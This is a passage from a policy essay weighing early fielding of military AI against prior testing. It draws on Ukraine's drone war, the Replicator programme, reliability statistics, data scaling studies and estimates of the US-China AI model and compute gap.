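Hegseth's memorandum also orders modular open architecture, in which the parts of a system connect through published interfaces, so that the military can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. A modular drone could receive a better image-recognition model and keep its camera and radio. Modularity and frequent updates together should remove much of the lock-in that comes from large stocks. France would have needed millions of new rifles to replace the Lebel, but a force can copy a new image-recognition model onto thousands of drones at little cost, provided their chips are powerful enough to run it.

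The interfaces themselves are harder to replace, because every part depends on them. The Lebel rifle's cartridge was one such interface. France built other rifles and machine guns while the Lebel was in service, but they had to fire the same awkward cartridge, which is why the Chauchat machine rifle had such a sharply curved magazine. A data format can be just as hard to replace. If an early targeting system labels every vehicle "tank", "truck" or "other", a later model that can recognise an ambulance cannot report ambulances as such until engineers have changed every map and database that uses the labels.

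Contracts can also limit what a modular design achieves. If one company owns an interface, or the records needed to retrain a model, the military may not be able to change suppliers without that company's help. The government can avoid this by buying the necessary rights at the start, but a rushed program may not negotiate them.

Habits are the hardest thing to update. After 2003 the Army prepared a large software update for Patriot, partly to fix the problems behind that year's friendly-fire shootdowns. When soldiers trained with the update and tested it, Hawley found that similar errors were still far too common. The training still emphasized completing events more than crew performance. Army evaluators concluded that the updated system required more skill than the training standard provided. This is one update to one system, but it suggests that better software can make a training problem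 worse.

Organisations also tend to fit new tools into old routines. In her review of Jon Lindsay's *Information Technology and Military Power*, the computer scientist Susan Landau describes FalconView, mission-planning software that National Guard pilots developed with university programmers in the 1990s. It was easy to use and became popular, but it brought its users into conflict with the military bureaucracy. A modular system makes such a tool easier to connect, but people still need permission to use it.

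Frequent updates may also make it harder for operators to know when to trust a system. An operator who has learned that a model mistakes buses for missile launchers must check after every update whether it still does. If a new model arrives every month, crews may never get to know any version well. The force could release urgent fixes immediately and hold back larger changes until crews have practised with them, but that would give up some of the speed Hegseth wants.

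## Do forces learn more by fielding AI early than by testing it first?

Supporters of early fielding see frequent updates as one of its main benefits, because each update can fix a problem users have just found. They accept that an untested system will have faults, but they expect a force that repeatedly uses and fixes it to overtake one still running trials.

### The case for learning in the field

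Operators often find uses for a system that its designers did not plan, as the JSTARS crews did in the Gulf in 1991. They also find faults that the designers missed. Commanders need practice with a system before they can write sensible doctrine for it. General David Berger, who led the US Marine Corps until 2023, wanted troops to have new tools as fast as possible. "Give them a 60% solution, they'll figure it out," he said at an event transcribed in the Brookings Institution's *Replicator and Beyond* (2025).

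Clark and colleagues give the fullest recent version of this argument in their March 2026 report for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In what they call "Adaptation in Contact", engineers use data from contact with the enemy to change software, equipment and tactics, and the force receives the changes before the enemy can react. They argue that a force that does this faster can decisively defeat one with better weapons. They expect the next military revolution to resemble that of the railways, which every major power had by the late nineteenth century but only Prussia organised itself to exploit in war.

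A force that updates its drones faster has an effective drone more of the time. Suppose an enemy needs three months to counter each version, and the force starts on the next version only once the enemy has done so. The force has an effective drone 75 per cent of the time if a new version takes a month, but 11 per cent of the time if it takes two years.

The same arithmetic also supports quick tests. If half of the untested versions don't work, the force needs two attempts on average, and its 75 per cent falls to 60. Two weeks of tests that raised each version's chance of working to 90 per cent would bring the figure to 64, but three months of tests would cut it to 40.

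Clark and colleagues seem to agree, because they want the force to receive "validated" changes and propose simulations that test each one under stress. In *Adaptation as Advantage in Modern Warfare*, a From the Crow's Nest podcast episode about the report, Clark says that developing ideas faster is little use if they then have to wait for a test range. He wants to speed up testing rather than skip it.

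### How the cycle works in Ukraine

In Ukraine, drone operators report problems to developers who work close to the front and send software updates during the fighting. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) describes how charities raise money for urgent equipment within days, while the Brave1 programme moves commercial technology into combat within weeks. Small firms, volunteer engineers and soldiers work almost as one organisation.

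CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes a similar cycle in Russia's development of the Geran, a copy of the Iranian Shahed attack drone. Ukraine jams the satellite signals that guide the Geran, and Russia responds with antennas that have more elements and can cancel interference from more directions. The Geran's antenna had four elements in 2023 and 16 by March 2025. Two factories try different solutions, and their engineers can change the drone without lengthy recertification. Ukrainian forces shot down one Geran a week after a factory had installed its satellite receiver.

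Moving this fast can lead to losses. Ukraine intercepted 77 per cent of Gerans in February 2024 and 97 per cent in May. An apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to the layout of a new eight-element antenna, which put two four-element units side by side. CSIS is not certain that the Geran carried this antenna. If it did, a ground test with several jammers might have revealed the flaw before Russia lost the drones. By January 2025, eight months after the interception rate peaked, Gerans were using a circular layout like the one the report recommended.

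Estimates of the cycle's length vary widely, partly because they measure different things. The table draws on the Brookings event, CSIS, The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025), an article from the think tank CEPA, and Defense.info's *Russian Learning from Ukrainian Drone Warfare* (2025).

| What the figure measures | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian software updates | days or weeks | Brookings Institution |
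| New drones and defences against them, both sides | two weeks to three months | CEPA |
| Time before new battlefield technology needed replacing, 2022 | about seven months | The Strategist |
| The same, 2024 | three to four months | The Strategist |
| The same, early 2025 | four to six weeks | The Strategist |
| Russian response to a Ukrainian innovation | three to six months | Defense.info |
| A modem for the Geran, from first known use to nearly all drones | 19 months | CSIS |

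The modem began as a box taped to one drone's tail in November 2023. Ukrainian analysts thought it reported the drone's position so that the Russians could locate air defences by where the signal was lost. The idea was quick to try, but the modem took more than a year and a half to become standard. The shortest times in the table therefore describe software and improvised changes better than equipment for a whole force.

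Ukraine's experience supports the claim that a force must adapt quickly to survive, but gives less support to the claim that the faster learner wins. Clark credits Ukraine's early success to faster adaptation, and says the war is now a stalemate partly because Russia has learned to adapt too. The Strategist reports that Russia has overtaken Ukraine in some areas, such as the large-scale use of drones controlled through fibre-optic cable, which cannot be jammed. It quotes Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former head of Ukraine's AI committee, who thinks the real competition is over who can produce more.

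Most of this evidence also concerns airframes, radios and antennas. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026) find in *Mapping the MilTech War* that AI at the front mostly does narrow jobs, such as tracking a target or steering a drone after it loses its signal. The war therefore provides less evidence about how quickly a force can find and fix faults in AI that does more.

### What Replicator taught

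In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years to offset China's advantage in numbers. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense who launched it, and her speechwriter Aaron Sherman have written its history, *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), which puts the cost at about $1 billion over two years.

Replicator saved time mainly by running approvals in parallel. Officials could confirm on one secure call that a drone met a military need, instead of sending a memo from office to office for weeks. Hicks told an audience in 2024 "don't mistake this for concurrency", by which she meant building weapons before their design is finished. But Replicator did take some technical risks. Aditi Kumar, one of its managers, said at the Brookings Institution event that besides scaling up existing drones, it bet on new systems without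 knowing whether they would succeed.

Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had fielded hundreds of drones by the August 2025 deadline, short of its goal of thousands. T. S. Allen, who had directed this part of the programme until that summer, said thousands more were on contract. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group under Special Operations Command. Hicks and Sherman, who left government in January 2025, do not know whether the programme has since reached its goal.

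Allen's best example of learning came from an Army brigade that had no modern drones a year earlier. Its commander found the new ones were among his most lethal weapons, and his staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. An operational test with the same brigade would probably have found many of the same problems, but the brigade would have gone without modern drones in the meantime.

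The programme's managers also learned that drones are not much help to a commander without software to coordinate them. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters story, traces two accidents at sea to software failures and human error. In July 2025, during a Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing vessel, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued, and the Pentagon paused one supplier's software contract. The accidents were embarrassing, but they happened in tests, where failures do the least harm.

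It is hard to judge from public evidence how much the forces that would face China have learned from Replicator. The Congressional Research Service lists the drones' range and ability to handle bad weather as open questions. The American commander in the Pacific said in December 2025 his forces were exercising with the drones in secure spaces, so the most useful lessons may be secret.

### What a force needs in order to learn

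A force learns from a failure only if someone notices it, records it and finds the cause. War makes many failures obvious. If an AI tool overlooks a missile launcher hidden under a net, the launcher may fire and reveal the mistake. In a peacetime exercise, nobody notices the mistake unless the organizers know where the launcher was and check the tool's results against that position afterwards.

Crews may also work around a fault without reporting it, particularly if they expect blame. The technology and security think tank SCSP (2025) recommends that senior commanders define a range of acceptable failures. When crews do report an AI error, engineers can find the cause only if they also know which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it displayed and what the operator did next.

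The opponent has to be realistic too. The RAF's trials before the Second World War taught controllers more once the bombers began changing course. Clark says a force can learn what troubles an opponent only by facing one that thinks. In peacetime, he would use "grey zone" encounters, hostile acts short of war, for this. American forces, for example, at first used many expensive missiles against Houthi attacks from Yemen and only later worked out how to rely more on guns and jamming.

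Encounters like these are useful but can mislead. Clark suggests that the United States and China could each show the other behaviour they would not use in war. He also expects enemies in different regions to counter American systems in different ways, which limits what the United States can learn about China from fighting the Houthis.

Ruzic strongly favours faster battlefield feedback but concludes that Ukraine's system does not transfer to peacetime, because only a threat to a country's survival makes people accept its risks. He recommends borrowing parts of it, such as putting engineers with units. Since July 2025, Ukraine has also invited Western companies to test their products at the front, where they can test against a real enemy, though only Russia.

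### The rule of three

Even a well-recorded run of successes says little about rare failures. Let *f* be the chance that a system fails on any one mission. If missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that still fits a clean record reasonably well, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

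Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) ≈ −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, a system that has completed 30 missions without a failure could still have a true failure rate of about 10 per cent, and after 300 such missions the rate could still be 1 per cent. Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 coalition sorties in 2003, so showing that a repaired version was safer would take some 60,000 sorties without a mistake.

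Forces at war accumulate trials quickly. Ruzic reports that Bumblebee drones, which use AI to steer the last part of an attack, had flown more than 1,000 combat missions in Ukraine by spring 2025. A fault that occurs once in 300 flights has a 96 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 flights. A peacetime unit flying ten missions a week would need almost two years to reach 1,000.

Peacetime records are often weaker evidence than the rule of three implies. If crews report only one failure in five, 300 missions with no reported failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 5 per cent, rather than 1 per cent. Strictly speaking, the count of missions also restarts each time engineers change the software. A unit that flies 100 missions a month and receives a new model every month cannot show from its own record that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, even if it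 has no failures.

The missions also have to resemble the ones that matter. An AI system may do well in a familiar desert but badly on a wet coast full of vehicles that were not in its training data. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used.

Testers can find a rare fault in far fewer trials by creating the conditions most likely to cause it. If a fault appears once in 1,000 ordinary flights but once in ten under jamming, 30 jammed flights are about as likely to reveal it as 3,000 ordinary ones. This makes testing better than fielding for finding faults that people already suspect. But someone has to suspect jamming before testing for it, so fielding is better for finding faults that nobody thought to look for.

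### Fielding as a test

A force can get some of the benefits of both early fielding and testing by giving a new system to a few units and treating their use of it as a test. Clark suggests something close to this, fitting deployed units with instruments and making them part of the test programme. The Army is already evaluating several types of small drone through the Transformation in Contact initiative, according to Congressional Research Service (2026).

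Suppose three companies of soldiers receive an AI tool that identifies vehicles. Before the trial starts, independent evaluators decide what they want to learn and which results would end it. The software records every identification, and the evaluators compare a sample with what was really there. Other soldiers play an enemy who jams the links and disguises vehicles. The companies keep their old equipment, and nobody fires on the tool's advice alone.

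The evaluators might stop the trial if the tool labels friendly vehicles as hostile on at least three of its first 100 missions. This rule would have about an 8 per cent chance of stopping a tool that makes this error on 1 per cent of missions, and about an 88 per cent chance of stopping one that makes it on 5 per cent. Without a rule set in advance, officials could explain away each error as it occurred, much as British tank enthusiasts did with their exercises between the wars.

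Trials with users can also screen out systems that are not ready. Before Replicator, the Pentagon field-tested 23 projects in its Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve programme, and only nine were mature enough to pass to the services for further development and production. Sometimes a force can safely test a system while fielding it on a large scale, as the Pentagon did with MRAPs, armoured trucks that protected troops from roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. Casualties were about 75 per cent lower in MRAPs than in Humvees. But the MRAP used only proven technology, so there was less to discover.

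A force that skips tests may also collect complaints and send out fixes, but it gives the system to many units before it knows how often the system fails and before it has decided what would make it withdraw the system. In a staged trial, an early fault harms fewer people and loses the trust of fewer operators. A force could start such a trial within the 30 days that Hegseth allows for new commercial models, although most users would have to wait longer. That wait is probably worth it for a tool that helps choose targets, but it may not be for one that drafts routine memos.

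Staged fielding also has weaknesses. A few units fly few missions, so evaluators still need simulations and deliberately difficult tests to find rare failures. Early success can also create pressure to expand too soon, as it did when the Pentagon approved full production of JSTARS before testers were satisfied. A stopping rule helps only if someone has the authority to enforce it, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could presumably waive one based only on policy.

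## Does data from fielded AI build a lead that compounds?

Fielded systems reveal faults and produce data. A drone's camera records thousands of images on each flight, and engineers can use them to train the next version of its AI model. People who favour early fielding sometimes describe a loop in which more systems in use produce more data, more data makes better models, and better models lead to more use. If the loop is strong enough, a force that starts early could stay ahead permanently.

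In the Department of War memorandum of January 2026, Hegseth counts data among America's advantages, citing combat data from two decades of operations "that no other military can replicate". He adds that this advantage is "meaningless" if developers and operators cannot exploit it, and he seems to think they often can't. Lopez reports him saying that much of the services' data is held in separate silos. The memorandum gives officials seven days to justify refusing a data request from the department's AI office.

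### Adding up or compounding

Suppose two forces collect data at the same steady rate, but one began two years earlier. Its lead stays at two years of data and does not compound. It has three times as much data as its rival after the rival's first year, but only 1.2 times as much after the rival's tenth. A lead compounds if having more data makes a force collect faster, so that the ratio between the two forces' data holds or grows.

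A model's error rate often falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, *D*:

error = *c* × *D*^(−*a*)

Here *c* is a constant, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the error rate falls as data grows. If *a* is 0.1, doubling the data cuts the error rate by about 7 per cent, and ten times the data cuts it by about 21 per cent. The force that started two years early would then make about 10 per cent fewer errors than its rival after the rival's first year, and about 2 per cent fewer after the rival's tenth.

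The lead compounds only if better models bring in much more data. Suppose error falls as *D*^(−*a*), where *D* is the amount of data collected so far, and the rate of collection rises as (1/error)^*b*. The rate then grows as *D*^(*ab*), and the early starter's ratio holds only if *ab* is at least 1. If *a* is 0.1, *b* would have to be 10, so a 1 per cent fall in errors would have to raise the rate of collection by about 10 per cent. A popular website might occasionally achieve that, but a military probably would not, because the number of drones it flies depends largely on budgets and factories.

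Research on companies is divided over how well data protects a leading firm. *Competing Bandits* (2020) says the economist Hal Varian and others argue that diminishing returns weaken the feedback loop between data and customers. It objects that their argument considers each firm's learning in isolation, although a firm with a better algorithm also attracts customers and so gets better data. In a simulation in *The Perils of Exploration under Competition* (2019), one firm served the market alone before a second entered. The first firm's early data gave it a substantial boost even when the researchers erased its reputation.

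A firm that wins a customer also takes that customer's data away from its rival. Militaries don't compete for data this way in peacetime, since a Chinese drone records just as much however many drones the Americans fly. In war they do to some extent, because a drone that is shot down stops recording.

A small lead can still matter near a threshold, as *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) points out for firms. Suppose commanders will use a targeting tool only if it is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. A force with an error rate of 0.9 per cent can use its tool, while a rival at 1.1 per cent cannot. With *a* at 0.1, the rival would need more than seven times as much data to match the leader's error rate, unless it found another way to cut its errors.

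### Measured exponents

Most of the available measurements come from civilian tasks. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained models on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving to predict a car's path over the next three seconds, and measured how far the predicted end point was from the real one. The error fell towards a floor that more data would not remove, and the part above the floor shrank as a power of the training hours, with an exponent of about 0.4. At 8,192 hours the floor made up about 93 per cent of the remaining error. They estimate that cutting the error by another 1 per cent would take about 4,000 more hours, and cutting it by 5 per cent about 273,000.

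A larger model matched a smaller model's best result with 63 per cent less data, so a rival with less data but more computing power could make up some of the difference. When the models had to steer a simulated car, the distance they drove between failures stopped increasing beyond 256 hours of training data.

Satellite imagery is closer to military work. In *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models*, Wickrema, Mace and colleagues (2025) found an exponent of only 0.03 with up to a million satellite images. The estimate is shaky because they fitted it to three of six training runs after the other three got stuck. It also describes a model's general training score, not how often it misses a missile launcher. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) gives exponents for more ordinary predictions, again above a floor.

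| Task | Exponent | Cut in error from doubling the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a car's path | 0.40 | 24 per cent of the part above the floor | Naumann and colleagues |
| Weather | 0.18 | 12 per cent of the part above the floor | *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* |
| Cooking time | 0.16 | 11 per cent of the part above the floor | *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* |
| Satellite images | 0.03 | 2 per cent | Wickrema and colleagues |
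| Delivery time | 0.006 | 0.4 per cent of the part above the floor | *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* |

Rare situations may explain part of the variation. *Effective Frontiers* (2026) derives the exponent from how quickly frequency falls when situations are ranked from most to least common. If the frequency of the *k*th most common situation is proportional to *k*^(−*α*), the exponent is (*α* − 1)/*α*. An *α* of 2.1 gives 0.52, while an *α* of 1.3, which means many more rare situations, gives 0.23. War probably has many rare situations, so each additional flight is likely to record mostly situations already in the training data.

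The variety of data matters more than its volume. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), robots learned to pour water and position a computer mouse. They kept improving as researchers added new rooms and objects, but in one test with more than 6,400 demonstrations, improvement levelled off at about 800. Similarly, a thousand more flights over the same desert would probably do little to improve a military AI system.

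None of these studies measures the whole loop. *Teach and Grow* (2026) notes that existing scaling laws for robots mostly describe training before deployment, not continued learning from use afterward.

### Data from a different war

American data may be hard to replicate but of limited use against China. Steckler and Winter-Levy (2026) point out in *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* that American combat data comes largely from overhead surveillance and operations against weaker opponents. Footage of pickup trucks in Iraq does little to prepare a model for Chinese warships using jammers and decoys. American warships produce about 150 terabytes of sensor data a day, some of which must be more relevant, but a senior navy technology officer says the navy captures only "minuscule percentages" of it.

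Image recognition can get much worse when conditions change. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 360 photographs of military vehicles without camouflage. For locating and naming vehicles correctly, the model scored 86.6 out of 100 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Its score was lowest, at 54.1, on vehicles camouflaged with branches and leaves. The camouflaged test set had only 303 photographs, mostly close-ups from the ground in which the vehicle was still easy to see. Vehicles would often be harder to identify in images taken by a drone from above and at a distance.

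An enemy can also design camouflage to fool AI. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports that, in a small test on edited photographs, such patterns cut a vehicle detector's score from 99.5 to 38.2 per cent. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) discusses how software can monitor a fielded model for signs that conditions have changed. That would warn a force that its old data no longer fit, but the force would still need new data.

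Data that goes out of date quickly cannot support a long lead. Suppose images of enemy drones are useful for six months. A force that has collected them for two years then has only six months' worth of useful images, and a rival collecting at the same rate catches up in six months. When drones change as fast as they do in Ukraine, the force collecting the most now has the advantage, almost regardless of who started first.

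### What Ukraine collects and shares

Ukraine probably has the best data on modern land warfare. It has recorded millions of hours of drone footage since February 2022, according to The Decoder's *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*. Euromaidan Press's *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* (2026) reports that more than 9,000 Ukrainian drones are in the air, collecting many terabytes a day. The quality varies a lot, and one developer said the hard part was getting enough properly cleaned and labelled footage.

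Much of the footage goes into DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to follow the battle. The team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs, a platform for training AI models. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine says in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that the platform has 5 million labelled frames showing tanks, artillery, infantry, drones and other targets. The ministry says a system trained on these frames processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and detects 70 per cent of enemy targets. It gives no false alarm rate, so the 70 per cent is hard to judge.

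This is an example of the data loop. In an earlier announcement by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, *12,000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*, officials said that engineers kept retraining the model on new footage, which improved detection even in difficult conditions. But Ukraine flies so many drones because it is fighting a war. An American force that fielded similar drones in peacetime would get far less useful data from them, because nobody would really be trying to hide from them.

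Ukraine started a second platform, the Brave1 Dataroom, with the American company Palantir in January 2026 (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). The platform specialises in images of aerial targets such as Shahed drones. By June, more than 100 Ukrainian companies had access, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine (*Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*).

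Ukraine has also opened its data to allies. It announced the policy on 12 March 2026 and a partnership with Germany in April. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Ukraine signed an agreement on 24 August giving Britain access to Avengers Labs. The first product is meant to protect a British base from protesters and spies. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Britain then invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses. Ukraine removes identifying details from the data and delays its release, and companies cannot download it.

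The computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение reported on 27 November that Ukraine would merge the Brave1 Dataroom and Avengers Labs (*Платформи Brave1 Dataroom та Avengers Labs об'єднають для створення AI-моделей*). By then the Dataroom had more than 130 companies, which had developed over 1,000 models for intercepting aerial targets. Denmark had also joined Britain as a partner in Avengers Labs.

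### Who else can get the data

The United States can benefit from Ukraine's data without fielding anything early itself. In June 2026 the American company Enabled Intelligence added more than 500,000 hours of labelled footage from the war to its library. UNITED24 Media's *500,000 Hours of Ukraine Combat Footage Are Now Training the Next Generation* says the collection is available to approved users in the United States, Ukraine and NATO-allied nations.

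Sharing data with allies does not by itself reduce an American lead over China, but each additional user could leak the data. Ukraine's ban on downloads protects the footage better than it protects what a model has learned from it, because companies must be able to take their trained models off the platform for them to be useful. Ukraine can also withdraw access, so the United States cannot treat this data as its own.

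Russia has its own footage of the same war, including attacks on Western equipment. Analysts quoted by Euromaidan Press think Russia is behind Ukraine in organising its data, partly because it had relied on Western servers for storage. The article suggests China might provide storage in return for data or money, but offers no evidence of such a deal. If China got the footage, it could learn how American-made vehicles look and behave under attack. China can also record American ships and aircraft near its coast without anyone's help.

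### Synthetic data and simulation

A follower that lacks real images can generate synthetic ones. Stein and colleagues used Qwen Image Edit, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that anyone can download, to add camouflage to their photographs of vehicles. When these edited images made up a quarter of the training data, the score on real camouflaged vehicles rose from 56.8 to 69.9, recovering about 44 per cent of the loss without any real photographs of camouflage. Drawing black bars across the vehicles recovered about a fifth.

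The method worked less well for multi-spectral camouflage, which was probably rare in the training data for Alibaba's model. Adding the model's edited images lowered the score on these vehicles from 75.4 to 70.9. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 14 real photographs of such camouflage and used more edited images, and the score reached 79.8. Real data was valuable here, but a rival could get 14 photographs by spying or searching the internet.

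A follower can also get more out of its data by training on it more than once. *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?* (2026) reports that a model for generating driving videos kept improving as it trained repeatedly on the same 5,500 hours, and that repeated data worked about as well as new data. This may not hold for models that recognise targets.

Hegseth's strategy includes a simulation project, Ender's Foundry, meant to keep the United States ahead of enemies that use AI. But as simulation improves, America's combat data becomes less of an advantage, even if no other military can replicate it. Steckler and Winter-Levy doubt that any simulation can match the unpredictability of a real battlefield. They are probably right about enemy behavior, since programmers have to guess an enemy's tactics, but it is much easier to simulate how a known vehicle looks under a camouflage net.

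### The data worth having

General images of vehicles and terrain are common and easy to copy. Recordings of an enemy's current tactics are scarce, but they become less useful when the enemy changes tactics. Data on equipment that changes slowly, such as the sound of a particular submarine or the heat a missile gives off at launch, probably stays useful longest. Ships and missiles can stay in service for decades, and a rival without the right sensors in the right place cannot easily collect the same measurements. Intelligence services gather much of this data with existing sensors, so collecting it is not a strong reason to field immature AI.

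A force can learn how its own operators work with an AI tool, including which errors they catch and which they miss, only by having real units use it. A rival would struggle to copy the records of that use and would gain little from them, because they concern another force's equipment and training. These records are the best data from early fielding, although some lose their value each time the model changes.

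A force can collect data from a fielded tool without giving the tool to every unit. If a tenth of its units use the tool and produce a tenth of the data, its next model will make about 26 per cent more errors than it would after full fielding, assuming that errors fall as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of 0.1. Choosing units that work in very different conditions should narrow that gap, because varied data helps more than a larger amount of similar data.

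## How long does a lead in military AI last?

American companies make the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026, most estimates put the leading Chinese models four to nine months behind. The American lead in computing power is larger and will probably last longer. Outsiders know much less about which country leads in the AI that military units use, although that lead would matter most in a war.

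### The gap between models

Analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese AI models in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models could first do what Chinese models can do now. The forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will take to match today's best American models, so it depends on a forecast. Most published figures are backward-looking.

Both gaps depend on the choice of tests. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on how far the model's ability, *A*, exceeds the test's difficulty, *B*:

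score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*A* − *B*)))

A model scores 50 per cent when its ability equals the difficulty, and *k* sets how sharply scores rise with ability. Fitting this equation to all the results at once gives each model a single ability score. On this index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and about the start of 2026, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

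In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat two leading American models on most of the 35 tests that Moonshot published, none of which covered hacking or advanced mathematics. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), put K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index that favours short coding jobs and agent tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index, based on preliminary results. The analyst also estimated that Chinese models would take about 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced in April.

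Government testers usually compare a new Chinese model with the older American model it most resembles. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, did this for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an earlier comparison. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on hacking. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared Zhipu's next model with Mythos Preview. The analyst Dan Wang gave an overall estimate in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* on 12 November.

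| Chinese model | Compared on | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4, tested in April 2026 | general ability | about 8 | Digital Watch |
| GLM-5.2, June | general ability | about 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June | hacking | 4 to 7 | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July | Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 | scaling01 |
| GLM-5.3, tested in September | building complete cyberattacks | about 5 | Fasano and colleagues |
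| Leading models, November | overall judgement | 6 to 9 | Freedom Frequency |

The gap in hacking has narrowed quickly. AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In July 2026 K3 still scored only 32.2 per cent on American and British hacking tests, while top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Two months later GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks much as Mythos Preview could. In a joint report on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month margin no longer holds in cyber security. A week later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, but for Chinese models more broadly, so they could both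 be right.

Percentages make the gap look smaller. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the figure for June, and the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 per cent by October. But scores bunch together as models approach a test's maximum, so a 3 per cent gap may still take many months to close.

Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and the company then gave it only to selected cyber defenders. The American lead is therefore somewhat longer than the table suggests, but the armed forces benefit from the extra lead only if they can use the unreleased models.

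### Chips and electricity

Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity, and that the gap is widening. Chinese companies cannot legally buy the best American chips, and he expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close. Some Chinese companies rent or smuggle what they need.

The United States has also loosened its export controls, and in December 2025 the White House allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, an Army research scientist, notes in an article for the Modern War Institute that 18 of the world's 20 largest AI computing clusters then relied mainly on chips of that generation. But the Chinese government wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, which limits how much they gain from the change. China has far more room than the United States to expand its electricity supply.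 It has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200.

A sevenfold advantage in computing does not produce a proportionate lead in models. Dotterrer reports that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the computing power would need about 21 months to match today's best model, if both countries put the same share of their chips into training. Chinese models trail by much less than that, so their makers must be closing the gap in other ways, perhaps by copying or by concentrating their chips on fewer projects.

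Computing capacity also limits how many copies of a model a country can run. With equally good models, the side with seven times the capacity could have seven times as many AI analysts reading intercepted messages. The extra capacity helps less on a ship or drone that has lost its link to a data centre and must use the chips on board.

### What units actually have

A lead in models becomes a military lead only once units can rely on them. Let *g* be the number of months by which Chinese models trail American ones. Let *u* be the months American units need after a model's release before they can rely on it, and *v* the months that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), need with a Chinese model. Then

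lead = *g* + *v* − *u*

If *g* is six and both forces need a year, the American lead is six months. If American units need 18 months and the PLA needs 12, the lead disappears.

Public sources give fairly good estimates of *g* but very little on *u* or *v*. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes Chinese models as good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but says energy use and slow responses have kept the PLA from deploying them widely. American forces have used AI to help choose targets in Iran, so some units have working tools. To compare the two forces properly, one would need to know how many units have such tools, how old their models are and how often the tools fail.

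### How models spread

Most leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights can run and modify the model, so Chinese companies can build on each other's work. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) credits this with keeping them close to the frontier despite their shortage of chips. Dotterrer says frontier abilities reach consumer-grade hardware within about a year. A rival could then use them without a large data centre, which matters for drones and field headquarters.

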